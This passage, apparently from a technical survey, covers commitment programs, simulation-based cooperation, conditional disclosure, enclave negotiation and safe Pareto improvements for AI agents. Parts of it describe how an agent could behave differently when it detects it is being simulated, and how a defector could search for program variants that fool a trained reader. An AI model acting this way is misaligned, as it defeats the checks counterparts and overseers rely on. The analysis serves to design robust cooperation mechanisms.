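    return run(counterpart_program, against=this_program)
```

One kind of commitment program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the counterpart's play against it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops with probability ε at every level. The average depth is 1/ε levels, or 20 if ε is 5%. The innermost program cooperates and every program above it copies that action, so both players cooperate.

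If a player submits a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. The defector then earns 1 + 4ε on average, the same as it would against a default policy that cooperated with probability ε. Cooperating earns 3, so defecting earns no more than cooperating as long as ε is at most 0.5.

A player who randomises is harder to deter. At ε = 0.5, a program that cooperates half the time meets cooperation 75% of the time and earns 3.125, more than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation. A program that defects with a small probability d gains about 2d, because defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3. The copying program then defects about (1 − ε)d more often, and the deviator loses 3 each time. Deviating is therefore unprofitable if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε should be at most one third. Smaller values of ε deter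 deviation more strongly but make the program take longer to run.

#### Simulation with more players

If three players use Oesterheld's program and each copy simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below one half, this average is more than one, so the process may never end.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it plays an opening move. If the count is 3, it reconstructs three earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game by running every program with the first three numbers removed, then two, then one. It then chooses its own action in response to this history. The simulations have to end because each uses a lower count than the one that started it. They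 would still multiply rapidly, but many are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the expected running time finite.

The folk theorem for these programs covers any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating through shared randomness, provided each player gets strictly more than the minimum the others could hold them to. For a small enough ε, the programs have an equilibrium with those payoffs. They can punish defection as players do in a repeated game, although they play the real game only once.

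Without the shared numbers, simulation cannot support everything that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate defects with probability 3/4. Each of the others detects this at most 3/4 of the time, and they cannot coordinate their responses, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. The defecting pirate earns more than 10 on average, whether the others respond by hiring lawyers or by defecting. This problem does not arise in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions.

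#### What simulation needs from an opaque counterpart

A program can simulate its counterpart without anyone understanding the counterpart's networks. Simulation treats programs the same if they behave the same, and it can handle the veto wrapper, since a model that keeps reporting emergencies will also do so in the simulation. But the simulating program must be able to run the networks, either by holding the weights or through a service that answers its queries. The networks' owner may refuse this access because it can reveal private information, such as the highest price a buyer would pay.

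The networks also need realistic inputs. If the veto wrapper's model normally reads the owner's private sensors, a simulation without those readings shows how the wrapper behaves in a different situation. A language model that samples its answers would also have to take its random numbers from the shared sequence when it interacts with Cooper and colleagues' shared-randomness programs, which can detect and punish a program that uses private random numbers.

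Above all, the counterpart must not be able to distinguish a simulation from the real interaction. A program that could distinguish them would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real interaction, earning 5 against Oesterheld's program. In Cooper and colleagues' model this cannot happen, because a program receives only the other programs and the random numbers, and neither reveals whether another program is simulating it. A deployed wrapper, however, might detect a simulation by checking a clock or finding that it has no network connection. A learned component might respond to such clues even if nobody designed it to.

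### Asking a trained model to judge the counterpart

A wrapper can avoid both proofs and simulation by using a trained model, such as a language model, to predict whether the counterpart will cooperate. Suppose each wrapper cooperates if its model predicts cooperation and defects otherwise. Each model mistakes a defector for a cooperator with probability a and a cooperator for a defector with probability b, and the two models' errors are independent.

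When two of these wrappers meet, both cooperate with probability (1 − b)². With probability b(1 − b), a given player rejects the other while the other cooperates, and with probability b² both defect. Each player's average payoff is

3(1 − b)² + 5b(1 − b) + b² = 3 − b − b²

A defector averages 1 + 4a, by the same calculation as before. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if

a ≤ (2 − b − b²) / 4

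| Wrongly rejected cooperators (b) | Average payoff for cooperators | Highest tolerable a |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 2.89 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 2.61 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.31 |

Under these limits, a reader that accepts nearly half of all defectors could still sustain cooperation. However, a has to be the highest acceptance rate of any defecting program a player could find, because a player who wants to defect will look for the program most likely to fool the reader. The error rate on an ordinary set of test programs could be too low.

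A reader's error rate on the program a player submits can be much higher than its average error rate. Suppose a reader always gives the same verdict on the same program and wrongly accepts 5% of defecting programs. If a player can try 50 variations of a defecting program, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%. If one does, the player submits it, so a is 1 for that program even though the average error rate is 5%. Keeping the reader secret makes this search harder, but it also gives the counterpart less reason to trust the reader's verdicts.

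Opaque components allow an even simpler attack, in which a player publishes the standard wrapper but connects it to a reader that rejects everyone. If the counterpart's reader receives only the wrapper's text, it cannot distinguish this defector from an honest cooperator, so it accepts both with probability 1 − b. The defector earns 5 − 4b, which is more than the honest cooperator's 3 − b − b² for every b below 1. Reading the text more accurately cannot fix this, so the reader's weights must count as part of the program. For instance, both sides could use the same published model.

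Using the same model changes the calculation slightly, because the two sides may make the same mistakes. If they always accept or reject together, cooperators earn 3 − 2b on average, and the highest tolerable a when b is 10% falls from 0.47 to 0.45. More seriously, publishing the model lets every potential defector practise on it.

### Acting on partial information

A program might have no access to its counterpart's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study players who submit policies whose only information about each other is a number measuring how different they are. A trusted mediator might provide this number by comparing two neural networks without showing either owner the other's weights, but each owner would have to trust that the number was computed from the network that will make the decision.

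In their main example, each policy has a threshold θ and cooperates if the measured difference between the two policies is at most θ. The measured difference is the true difference between their thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, the true difference is 0 and both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold by a small amount δ, it defects with probability 2δ, because its threshold has fallen by δ and the measured difference has risen by δ. The other player defects with probability δ.

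Whether a player benefits from lowering the threshold depends on the game's payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gains only 1. The deviator gains 2δ and loses 3δ, so both players keep their thresholds at 1 and cooperate fully. With the payoff of 5 used above, defecting gains 2, and a player who lowers the threshold by 0.25 earns 3.125 instead of 3, so the same score does not sustain full cooperation.

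Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any outcome that gives each player at least the usual minimum payoff, some difference score makes that outcome an equilibrium. The score needs only two values, 0 if the counterpart has submitted the agreed policy and 1 otherwise. In effect, this moves the exact-copy test from the programs to whoever computes the score. That party must also decide whether the test includes the weights.

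More natural scores allow fewer outcomes, which can help players coordinate. In symmetric games where payoffs are sums of separate contributions, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff if the score meets certain conditions. But when Oesterheld and colleagues trained two randomly initialised policies against each other in turn, the policies usually ended up defecting. The researchers found partly cooperative equilibria after pretraining the policies to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies.

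#### Beliefs about the counterpart's program

Duclaux and colleagues use a more detailed kind of partial information. Each program receives a probability distribution over its possible counterparts. A modified DUPOC checks each one for a proof of cooperation and adds up the probabilities of those that pass. It cooperates if the total is at least α, which they call the caution level. With α at 0.8, it would cooperate if the distribution gave 85% to programs that pass and 15% to an unconditional defector. Unlike the original DUPOC, it can be exploited, because the counterpart may turn out to be the defector.

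They prove that partial information is useless if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. The outcomes of pure equilibria, in which players do not randomise over programs, are then the same as in the base game, which means mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The result applies when players can see each other's wrappers but every available wrapper lets a hidden network choose the final action, because a player can switch from cooperation to defection by replacing the network. A visible wrapper that guarantees cooperation in some situation violates the theorem's assumption, since no hidden replacement can make that wrapper defect there.

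Duclaux and colleagues then ran simulations with eight short programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1. Programs that earned more than average became more common in the population. When programs had full information about each other, all 1,000 simulated populations ended in full cooperation.

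For partial information, the researchers defined transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means the signal provides about 1.44 bits. A behavioural signal made programs that behaved similarly hard to tell apart, while a second type of signal did the same for programs with similar code. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium with the behavioural signal.

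| Caution level α | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

When α was 0.8, no equilibrium was fully cooperative at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Signals based on code needed a transparency of only 0.07 when α was 0.5, but also needed full transparency when α was 1. These results depend partly on an assumption about two pairings affected by the open question about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

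None of the eight programs contains a neural network, and none is designed to fool the signal. Transparency is also an average over programs, while a player who wants to defect will choose whichever program the signal describes worst. In a separate test with full information, Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DUPOC. Full cooperation still emerged in 97.5% of populations. But this program behaves almost exactly like an unconditional cooperator, so a blurred behavioural signal could easily make the two look the same and lead DUPOC to cooperate with a program that defects against it. The partial-information experiments did not include this program.

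## Revealing private information only to agents that commit

Two wrappers can read each other's code in full and still lack private information, such as how much the other side's owner would pay or how strong its army is. This lack of information can prevent a deal even when both sides can make binding commitments. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) propose that an agent disclose its private information only to counterparts whose commitments meet a stated condition, and they prove which outcomes this makes possible.

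### A war over unknown strength

Their main example adapts a model of war from political science. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and country 2 either accepts or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole territory, and each side suffers losses from fighting.

Suppose the cost is 0.1 each, and country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 2 knows which it is, while country 1 considers the two equally likely. A strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and a weak one expects 0.2, so country 1 has two sensible offers:

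| Offer to country 2 | Weak country 2 | Strong country 2 | Country 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Accepts | Accepts | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | Accepts, leaving country 1 with 0.8 | Fights, leaving country 1 with 0.2 | 0.5 |

Country 1 makes the low offer, and war follows whenever country 2 is strong. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, gives the general condition. If p_S and p_W are the winning probabilities of a strong and a weak country 2, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of fighting, country 1 prefers the low offer when the probability of a strong opponent is below

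(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂)

Here this is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the actual probability is one half.

If country 2 is strong, war gives country 1 a payoff of 0.2 and country 2 a payoff of 0.6. A peaceful split of 0.3 and 0.7 would give each side 0.1 more. But country 2 cannot get this split just by saying that it is strong, because a weak country would say the same.

Country 2 could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Suppose country 1 gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.2 if country 1 raids the weak point, while country 1 loses 0.2 if it raids the other site. Without an inspection, country 1 would lose 0.05 on average from a raid, so it doesn't raid. After an inspection, it would offer a strong country 2 a share of 0.6 and then raid the weak point, leaving country 2 with 0.4. Country 2 is better off refusing the inspection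 and fighting, which gives it 0.6.

Conditional disclosure avoids this. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to offer a strong opponent 0.7 and not to raid. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 and country 1 gets 0.3.

The paper's version of the deal gives a weak country 2 a share of 0.3. With these numbers, country 1 averages 0.5, the same as it gets from the low offer, so country 2 receives the whole benefit of avoiding war. If the deal gave a weak country 2 only 0.2, country 1 would average 0.55. Conditional disclosure makes both deals possible but does not determine which one results.

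### Which outcomes the players can reach

In the general model, each player i has a type tᵢ, and all the players know how likely each combination of types is. Country 2's type consists of its strength and its weak point. The vector t lists every player's type, t₋ⱼ lists the types of everyone except player j, and uⱼ is player j's payoff.

A plan μ specifies what everyone does for each combination of types, possibly with some randomness. If the players follow it, player j with type tⱼ expects

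xⱼ(tⱼ) = E[ uⱼ(t, μ(t)) | tⱼ ]

A payoff is feasible if some plan produces it. Three further conditions matter.

**Interim individual rationality** sets a minimum for each player. "Interim" means that players know their own types but not the others'. The payoff meets this condition if, for each player j, the other players have a punishment τ such that, for every type tⱼ and every action aⱼ,

xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ E[ uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ(t₋ⱼ)) | tⱼ ]

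Player j does at least as well under the plan as it would with its best response to the punishment. The same τ has to work against all of j's types, because the punishers may not know which type they face. Country 1's minimum is 0.4, its average payoff if country 2 always fights.

**Incentive compatibility** means that no player would gain if the others mistook its type for another type sⱼ:

xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ E[ uⱼ(t, μ(sⱼ, t₋ⱼ)) | tⱼ ]

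The conditional peace deal violates this condition, since a weak country 2 gets 0.3 but would get 0.7 if it passed for strong.

**Ex post efficiency** means that, given the players' actual types, no other plan would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. War is not ex post efficient because fighting destroys value the countries could have shared. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that in some bargaining problems no acceptable outcome is both efficient and incentive compatible. An agreement that does not need to be incentive compatible can therefore achieve more.

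### The disclosure device and its folk theorem

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each player submits a commitment device with two functions:

- The response function rᵢ(d₋ᵢ, c) chooses an action. Its inputs are the other players' devices, d₋ᵢ, and a public random signal c that lets players coordinate.
- The disclosure function yᵢ(d₋ᵢ) returns a 1 or a 0 for each other player. A 1 means that player i discloses its type to that player, and a 0 means that it discloses nothing.

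As in Kalai and colleagues' model, responding to devices prevents circular conditions. Disclosure happens before the players act, so each player can take into account any types it has learned.

The folk theorem says that the equilibrium payoffs of this game are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. To reach such a payoff, the players all submit devices from an agreed set, which follow these rules:

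1. Disclose your type to every player who submitted the agreed device, and to nobody else.
2. If everyone submitted the agreed device, carry out your part of the plan μ.
3. If one player submitted something else, carry out the punishment against that player.

When everyone complies, the players learn each other's types and can follow the plan. If player j deviates, the others still disclose their types to one another, so they can coordinate a punishment that depends on those types. By the definition of individual rationality, player j then gets no more than it would have under the plan.

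Conversely, if a proposed payoff falls below the minimum, some type of some player can do better by ignoring the agreement and choosing its best action, whatever the other players do. The proposal is therefore not an equilibrium.

Punishers must hide their types from a deviator because one that knows them might escape the punishment. Suppose a deviator can take one of two roads and earns 10 if it chooses the unguarded one and nothing otherwise. The punisher can guard only the road near its base, and the location of the base is its type. A deviator that considers both locations equally likely earns 5 on average, but one that knows the location earns 10. If an agreement gives the deviator 6 for complying, the threat therefore deters deviation only if the location stays secret.

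The theorem does not require incentive compatibility because disclosures in the model are always true. A weak country 2 that submits the agreed device discloses its weakness and gets 0.3. It can avoid disclosing by submitting another device, but then it faces the punishment instead of receiving the strong country's 0.7.

### What weaker forms of disclosure can achieve

#### Commitment without proof

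In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, Forges (2013) gave players conditional commitments but no way to prove their types. Equilibrium payoffs must then be incentive compatible as well as feasible and individually rational. In *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games* (2016), she considered players who exchange unverified statements and can still reject a contract afterwards.

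In the war example, the incentive condition requires any deal that always avoids war to give both types of country 2 the same average share. A share of 0.6 would satisfy a strong country 2 and leave country 1 with 0.4. Forges's theorem allows this deal, because country 1 would also average 0.4 if country 2 punished a deviation by fighting. But country 1 would rather make the low offer and average 0.5. So with these numbers, peace is possible without disclosure, although *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes conditional disclosure as necessary for efficiency in its example. Without proof, the countries cannot have a peaceful split that depends on country 2's strength.

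#### Contracts that disclose to everyone

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) lets players write any contract that a formal language can express, including contracts that refer to other contracts. According to *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters), Forges and Kalai et al. instead avoid an infinite regress by restricting which contracts are available.

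A 2009 draft by Peters and Szentes uses the example of Pennsylvania, which exempts residents of another state from its income tax if that state has a "reciprocal" agreement. The challenge is to define "reciprocal" without simply adding a special word to the language. They assign each text a number, its Gödel code, and write a template with a blank x:

> Cooperate if the other contract's code is the code of the text you get by decoding x and filling its blank with x. Otherwise, defect.

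If we fill the blank with the template's own code, the text it describes is the completed contract. The contract therefore cooperates with exact copies of itself, even though the phrase "this contract" never appears in its text.

However, these contracts disclose players' private information unconditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a deviator can then exploit the players punishing it, as when it knows the guard's location. These contracts therefore support fewer outcomes than either Forges's devices or conditional disclosure.

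#### When the mere ability to prove is enough

Sometimes players disclose everything unconditionally. Suppose sellers of used cars can prove their cars' quality on a scale from 1 to 10. A buyer who can't distinguish the silent sellers offers them all an average price, so the seller of a 10 prefers to prove it. The best remaining car is now a 9, and its seller has the same reason to disclose. This continues until only the seller of a 1 is left, who gains nothing by disclosing. Economists call this process unraveling, and Grossman and Milgrom described it in 1981.

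Unraveling would also prevent the war if country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point. Country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness and offer 0.2, but would offer 0.6 if country 2 proved it was strong. An offer of 0.6 would leave a strong country 2 no better off than a war would, because country 1 makes the offer and keeps the savings from avoiding war. An offer slightly above 0.6 would give country 2 a reason to disclose its strength.

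Unraveling can fail if proof takes money or effort to provide, if others doubt that a player can provide it, or if it exposes something harmful. A player may also gain by sharing only part of what it could prove. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines when such a player can do as well as one that commits in advance to a disclosure rule.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* summarises in a table which payoffs players can reach when they can make conditional commitments about their actions. All these payoffs must also be feasible and interim individually rational.

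| Disclosure | Players can disclose only their whole type | Players can disclose any part of their type |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional** | No further requirement | No further requirement |
| **Unconditional** | Full unraveling or incentive compatibility | Full unraveling, or incentive compatibility after partial unraveling |

Even with partial disclosure, the condition is sometimes necessary, as an auction shows. Two firms each value a good at a random amount between 0 and 1, and both pay their bids whether or not they win. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation s, and each bids s²/2. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 bids 0.32 and wins with probability 0.8, so its average payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.32.

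With conditional disclosure, the firms can agree that the one with the lower valuation bids nothing and the other makes a tiny bid. If that bid is 0.01, the same firm's average payoff is 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632. This agreement is not incentive compatible, because the losing firm would like to overstate its valuation. It therefore depends on the firms proving their valuations, which they would not do unconditionally.

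### A program that discloses conditionally

The device in the folk theorem recognises only the exact devices that the players agreed on. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend Oesterheld's simulation program, which judges a counterpart by its behaviour. Their program can answer two questions: whether it discloses its type, and what action it takes. With two players, it amounts to this:

```
def disclose():
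    if U_now < ε:
        return True
    return run(counterpart.disclose) and (
        run(counterpart.act) in [target, punishment]
        or U_next < ε)

def act():
    if U_next < ε:
        if run_briefly(counterpart.disclose):
            return target
        return punishment
    if not run(counterpart.disclose):
        return punishment
    if U_now < ε or run(counterpart.act) == target:
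        return target
    return punishment
```

Here, `target` is each player's part of the agreed plan, given the types that the players have disclosed. `U_now` and `U_next` are random numbers between 0 and 1 for the current level of simulation and the next one. All programs at a given level receive the same numbers. The function `run_briefly` stops the counterpart's program if it tries to run another program.

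Usually both random numbers are above ε. The program then checks that the counterpart discloses its type and simulates the counterpart's action. It plays the target action only if the counterpart does too. The disclosure function also accepts a counterpart that punishes, because with three or more players the punishers need to learn each other's types.

The simulations stop when the random numbers at two consecutive levels are both below ε. The disclosure function then returns `True` immediately, and the action function needs only a brief check. As in Oesterheld's program, cooperation passes back up the chain, so two copies always disclose their types and play the target actions.

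If each call drew its own random numbers, the simulations might never end, as with three copies of Oesterheld's program. Sharing the numbers also ensures that disclosure and cooperation happen together, which matters because a program that has access only to its own type may be unable to determine its target action. The programs can't detect which level they are on, so they can't treat a simulation differently from the real interaction.

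The program is slightly exploitable because it sometimes cooperates without checking the counterpart's action. If ū is the highest payoff any player can get in the base game, the theorem guarantees that a deviator gains at most

δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

At ε = 5%, δ is about 11% of ū, and two consecutive numbers below ε appear after 420 levels on average. At 1%, δ is only 2% of ū, but the average rises to 10,100 levels. Since the number of calls can double at each level, a proof that the program eventually stops does not show that it stops in a reasonable time. Storing and reusing the results of identical calls, as Cooper and colleagues do, would help a lot.

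The theorem also limits the deviator's gain but not the discloser's loss. With probability ε, the program discloses its type to anyone. If a raid lowers country 2's payoff by 0.2 and ε is 1%, this disclosure lowers its average payoff by at most 0.002. An agent whose secret is worth much more than the deal might find even a 1% chance of unconditional disclosure too high.

### Who certifies a type

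These results all assume that players cannot disclose a false type. Inspectors can count an army's tanks, but a software agent's type might be a number in a file, a pattern spread across a network's weights, or a fact about its owner that appears nowhere in the software.

Suppose a purchasing agent's wrapper reads a maximum price of 90 from a file and rejects anything higher. A seller who knows that this wrapper is running can tell from the file that the agent will not pay more than 90. But the seller can't rule out that the owner would pay 120, because the owner can write a number below their true limit to get a better deal. This incentive to lie arises before the program game begins, and the disclosure function can't remove it.

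If a learned component estimates the owner's valuation, the wrapper can guarantee that the estimate will be passed on, but not that it is correct. The seller could test the network or examine its weights, but that might also reveal how the agent negotiates over other goods. The network's other contents are then like country 2's weak point. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* makes this comparison for networks without clearly separate modules.

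The possible certifiers differ in what they can establish and in who gets to see the network.

| Certifier | What it can establish | Who sees the network |
|---|---|---|
| The owner signs a statement | That the owner made the claim | Nobody else |
| An independent evaluator tests the network | How the network behaves in the tests | The evaluator |
| The counterpart examines the network | Whatever it can work out from the weights | The counterpart |
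| A copy of the counterpart examines the network in a sealed environment | Whatever the copy can work out | The copy, which can report only the permitted answer |
| A zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a statement without revealing the data behind it | That a particular network gives a particular output | Nobody else |

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest the sealed environment, in which each agent places a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's complete code but cannot act outside the box. They report the actions and disclosures that the commitment devices specify. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device withheld, the box deletes its contents.

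This protects the rest of the network from exposure but doesn't make the weights easier to interpret. A copy that can't find the owner's maximum price in the network still can't certify it. DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from its private information, so the agent can publish one without the other. A wrapper would do this by storing the type in a separate file or module, with evidence from someone who can vouch for it.

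### Agents that inspect an invention and forget it

Some private information needs no separate proof. An investor who reads the plans for an invention can judge its worth, but may then use the idea without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem in 1962. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner.

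In their model, an invention is worth ω with investment, but an inventor working alone can obtain only a fraction α₀ of that value. If the inventor shows it to an investor without protection, the investor takes it for free. The inventor therefore discloses nothing and gets α₀ω, while the investor gets nothing.

With an enclave, the negotiation works as follows:

1. The inventor gives the invention to its agent, and the investor gives its agent a maximum budget.
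2. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they negotiate a price.
3. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either agent refuses, the enclave deletes everything.

The model assumes that the agents split the gains from the deal equally, so the price is ω(1 + α₀)/2. If the invention is worth 100 with investment and 40 without it, the price is 70. The inventor gets 70 instead of 40, and the investor gets 30 instead of nothing. The main theorem is that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium if the agents follow their owners' interests and the enclave is secure enough.

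Stephenson and colleagues also model what "secure enough" means. They split the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that k providers would have to collude to steal it. If P is the probability of catching the group and C is the penalty for each provider, theft does not pay as long as

ω ≤ kPC / (1 − P)

For five providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret, they take P to be 4.4% and C to be $7.5 billion, so the scheme can protect secrets worth up to about $1 billion. They call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result is sensitive to them. For example, they assume that a conspiracy of providers is easier to detect than separate breaches. Without that assumption, P falls to about 1.5% and the limit to about $340 million.

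The agents can also make mistakes. The budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. If the inventor's share is 60% and the payment errors are evenly spread around zero, the investor still profits on average with errors of up to 0.6 on a scale where the best invention is worth 1. Without a budget limit, the investor stops profiting when errors reach 0.4. But half the errors are underpayments, so half the deals fail. The investor's profit is measured against making no deal at all, so even a quite unreliable agent looks worthwhile. The model also assumes that errors are no larger for complicated inventions, although those are harder to assess.

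DiGiovanni and Clifton's agents disclose only after checking that the counterpart has made the required commitments, whereas the inventor's agent discloses first, inside the enclave, which releases only the agreed outcome. Agents in the enclave can therefore negotiate terms after seeing the invention, instead of specifying in advance how the deal will depend on it. Inspecting the whole invention also avoids surprises. A buyer who learns only that something lifts 10,000 pounds on little gasoline might expect a forklift and receive an elephant, as Stephenson and colleagues point out.

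The program that controls the enclave is a simple commitment program. If it releases nothing after a failed negotiation, the commitment to delete the invention holds whatever the learned negotiators output. But the program doesn't guarantee the inventor a fair price unless it also enforces a minimum, as a seller's pricing wrapper can.

Even if the enclave works, the agents may not use it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's questions about ten inventions. They varied what the models learned about the security of the negotiation and ran each case five times. Another language model scored how much each answer disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1.

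| What the model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The negotiation is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| The negotiation is in an enclave, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| The same claim, and an attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| The same claim, and an attestation check fails | 0.091 |

An attestation is a signed hardware report about which program is running. On average, an unsupported claim of security increased disclosure by 0.142, and a successful attestation check added only 0.023. After a successful check, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. When the check failed, all ten models disclosed less than they did with the unsupported claim.

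Bottazzi and Park did not use a real enclave or real attestations, and they inferred the models' confidence from how much the models disclosed. A model might disclose less for other reasons, such as general caution with confidential material. Still, the results suggest that a language model is a poor choice for deciding when disclosure is safe. A wrapper can instead follow a fixed rule and disclose the plans if and only if the attestation is valid and the counterpart's program meets the stated condition.

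## Delegating play so that every party is at least as well off

Commitment programs can support a wide range of outcomes, but the agents still have to settle on one. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Both would rather make a deal than crash. But if each expects the other to give way, neither will accept a deal that sometimes requires swerving, so they may crash. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), a seminar announcement, adds that players may hide what they expect as a bargaining tactic.

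An owner who leaves the demands to a learned component may not even know what their own agent will do. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents play that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever the agents' original strategies were. The parties can therefore agree to one without predicting how their agents would have played.

### Changing the game that delegates play

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for principals who each send a delegate to play a game. By default, each principal tells its delegate to play as well as it can. The principals can instead agree to forbid some actions and have the delegates pursue payoffs that differ from the principals' own. These changes must leave no principal worse off than under the default, whereas in classical strategic delegation a principal changes its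 delegate's incentives to gain an advantage.

The main example in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* is a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first:

| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
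|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Refraining with an army is better than either unarmed action, whatever the other country does. Sensible delegates will therefore arm, which leaves the four cells at the top left. These form a game of Chicken, and if both delegates demand the desert, the countries go to war.

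To avoid this, the countries tell their delegates to use only the unarmed actions, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it cost each country 5. The delegates then face this game:

| | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the same as in the armed game, so the delegates should make the same demands. The countries' real payoffs are also the same, except that when both delegates demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −5. For example, if each delegate demands it with probability 1/6, as in one equilibrium of the game, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 5/6 to 1. But the countries can see that the instructions are safe without knowing this probability.

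The false payoff of −5 is essential. If the delegates used the true payoff of 1, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did, so each country would always get 1. A country that expected to win the desert and get 2 would refuse this arrangement.

The argument depends on two assumptions about the delegates, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, state formally:

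- **Delegates drop dominated actions.** An action is strictly dominated if another action gives the player more whatever the others do. Delegates never choose such an action, and removing it doesn't change how they play the rest of the game.
- **Delegates play games of the same structure in the same way.** Two games are isomorphic if we can pair up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one game are a rescaled version of those in the other. A payoff v becomes mv + b, where m is positive and each player may have a different m and b.

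Under these assumptions, a new game is an SPI if, after we remove dominated actions, it has the same structure as the original, every outcome is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart in the original, and at least one outcome is strictly better for someone. In a simpler kind of SPI, every remaining outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as every remaining outcome of the original. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding an SPI is NP-complete under specific assumptions about the delegates, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

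The same reasoning can help an outsider who chooses which game others play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. A designer could use safe improvements to compare sets of rules without predicting which equilibrium people will reach under each.

### Whether a trained network meets the assumptions

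Training does not guarantee either assumption. A network might choose a dominated action in a situation unlike its training data, and removing an option it never chooses could still change its choice among the others. A language model might make bolder demands when it reads about diplomats than when it reads about armies, even if the payoffs are identical. And a network trained on real outcomes may not treat a quarrel as a war just because its instructions assign the quarrel a payoff of −5.

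A wrapper can enforce much of what the assumptions require without anyone having to understand how the model chooses. Before calling the model, it can delete the dominated actions, replace the action names with neutral labels, rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, and put the actions in a standard order. Two games with the same structure then produce the same input. Given the same random numbers, the model returns the same answer, which the wrapper translates back into an action.

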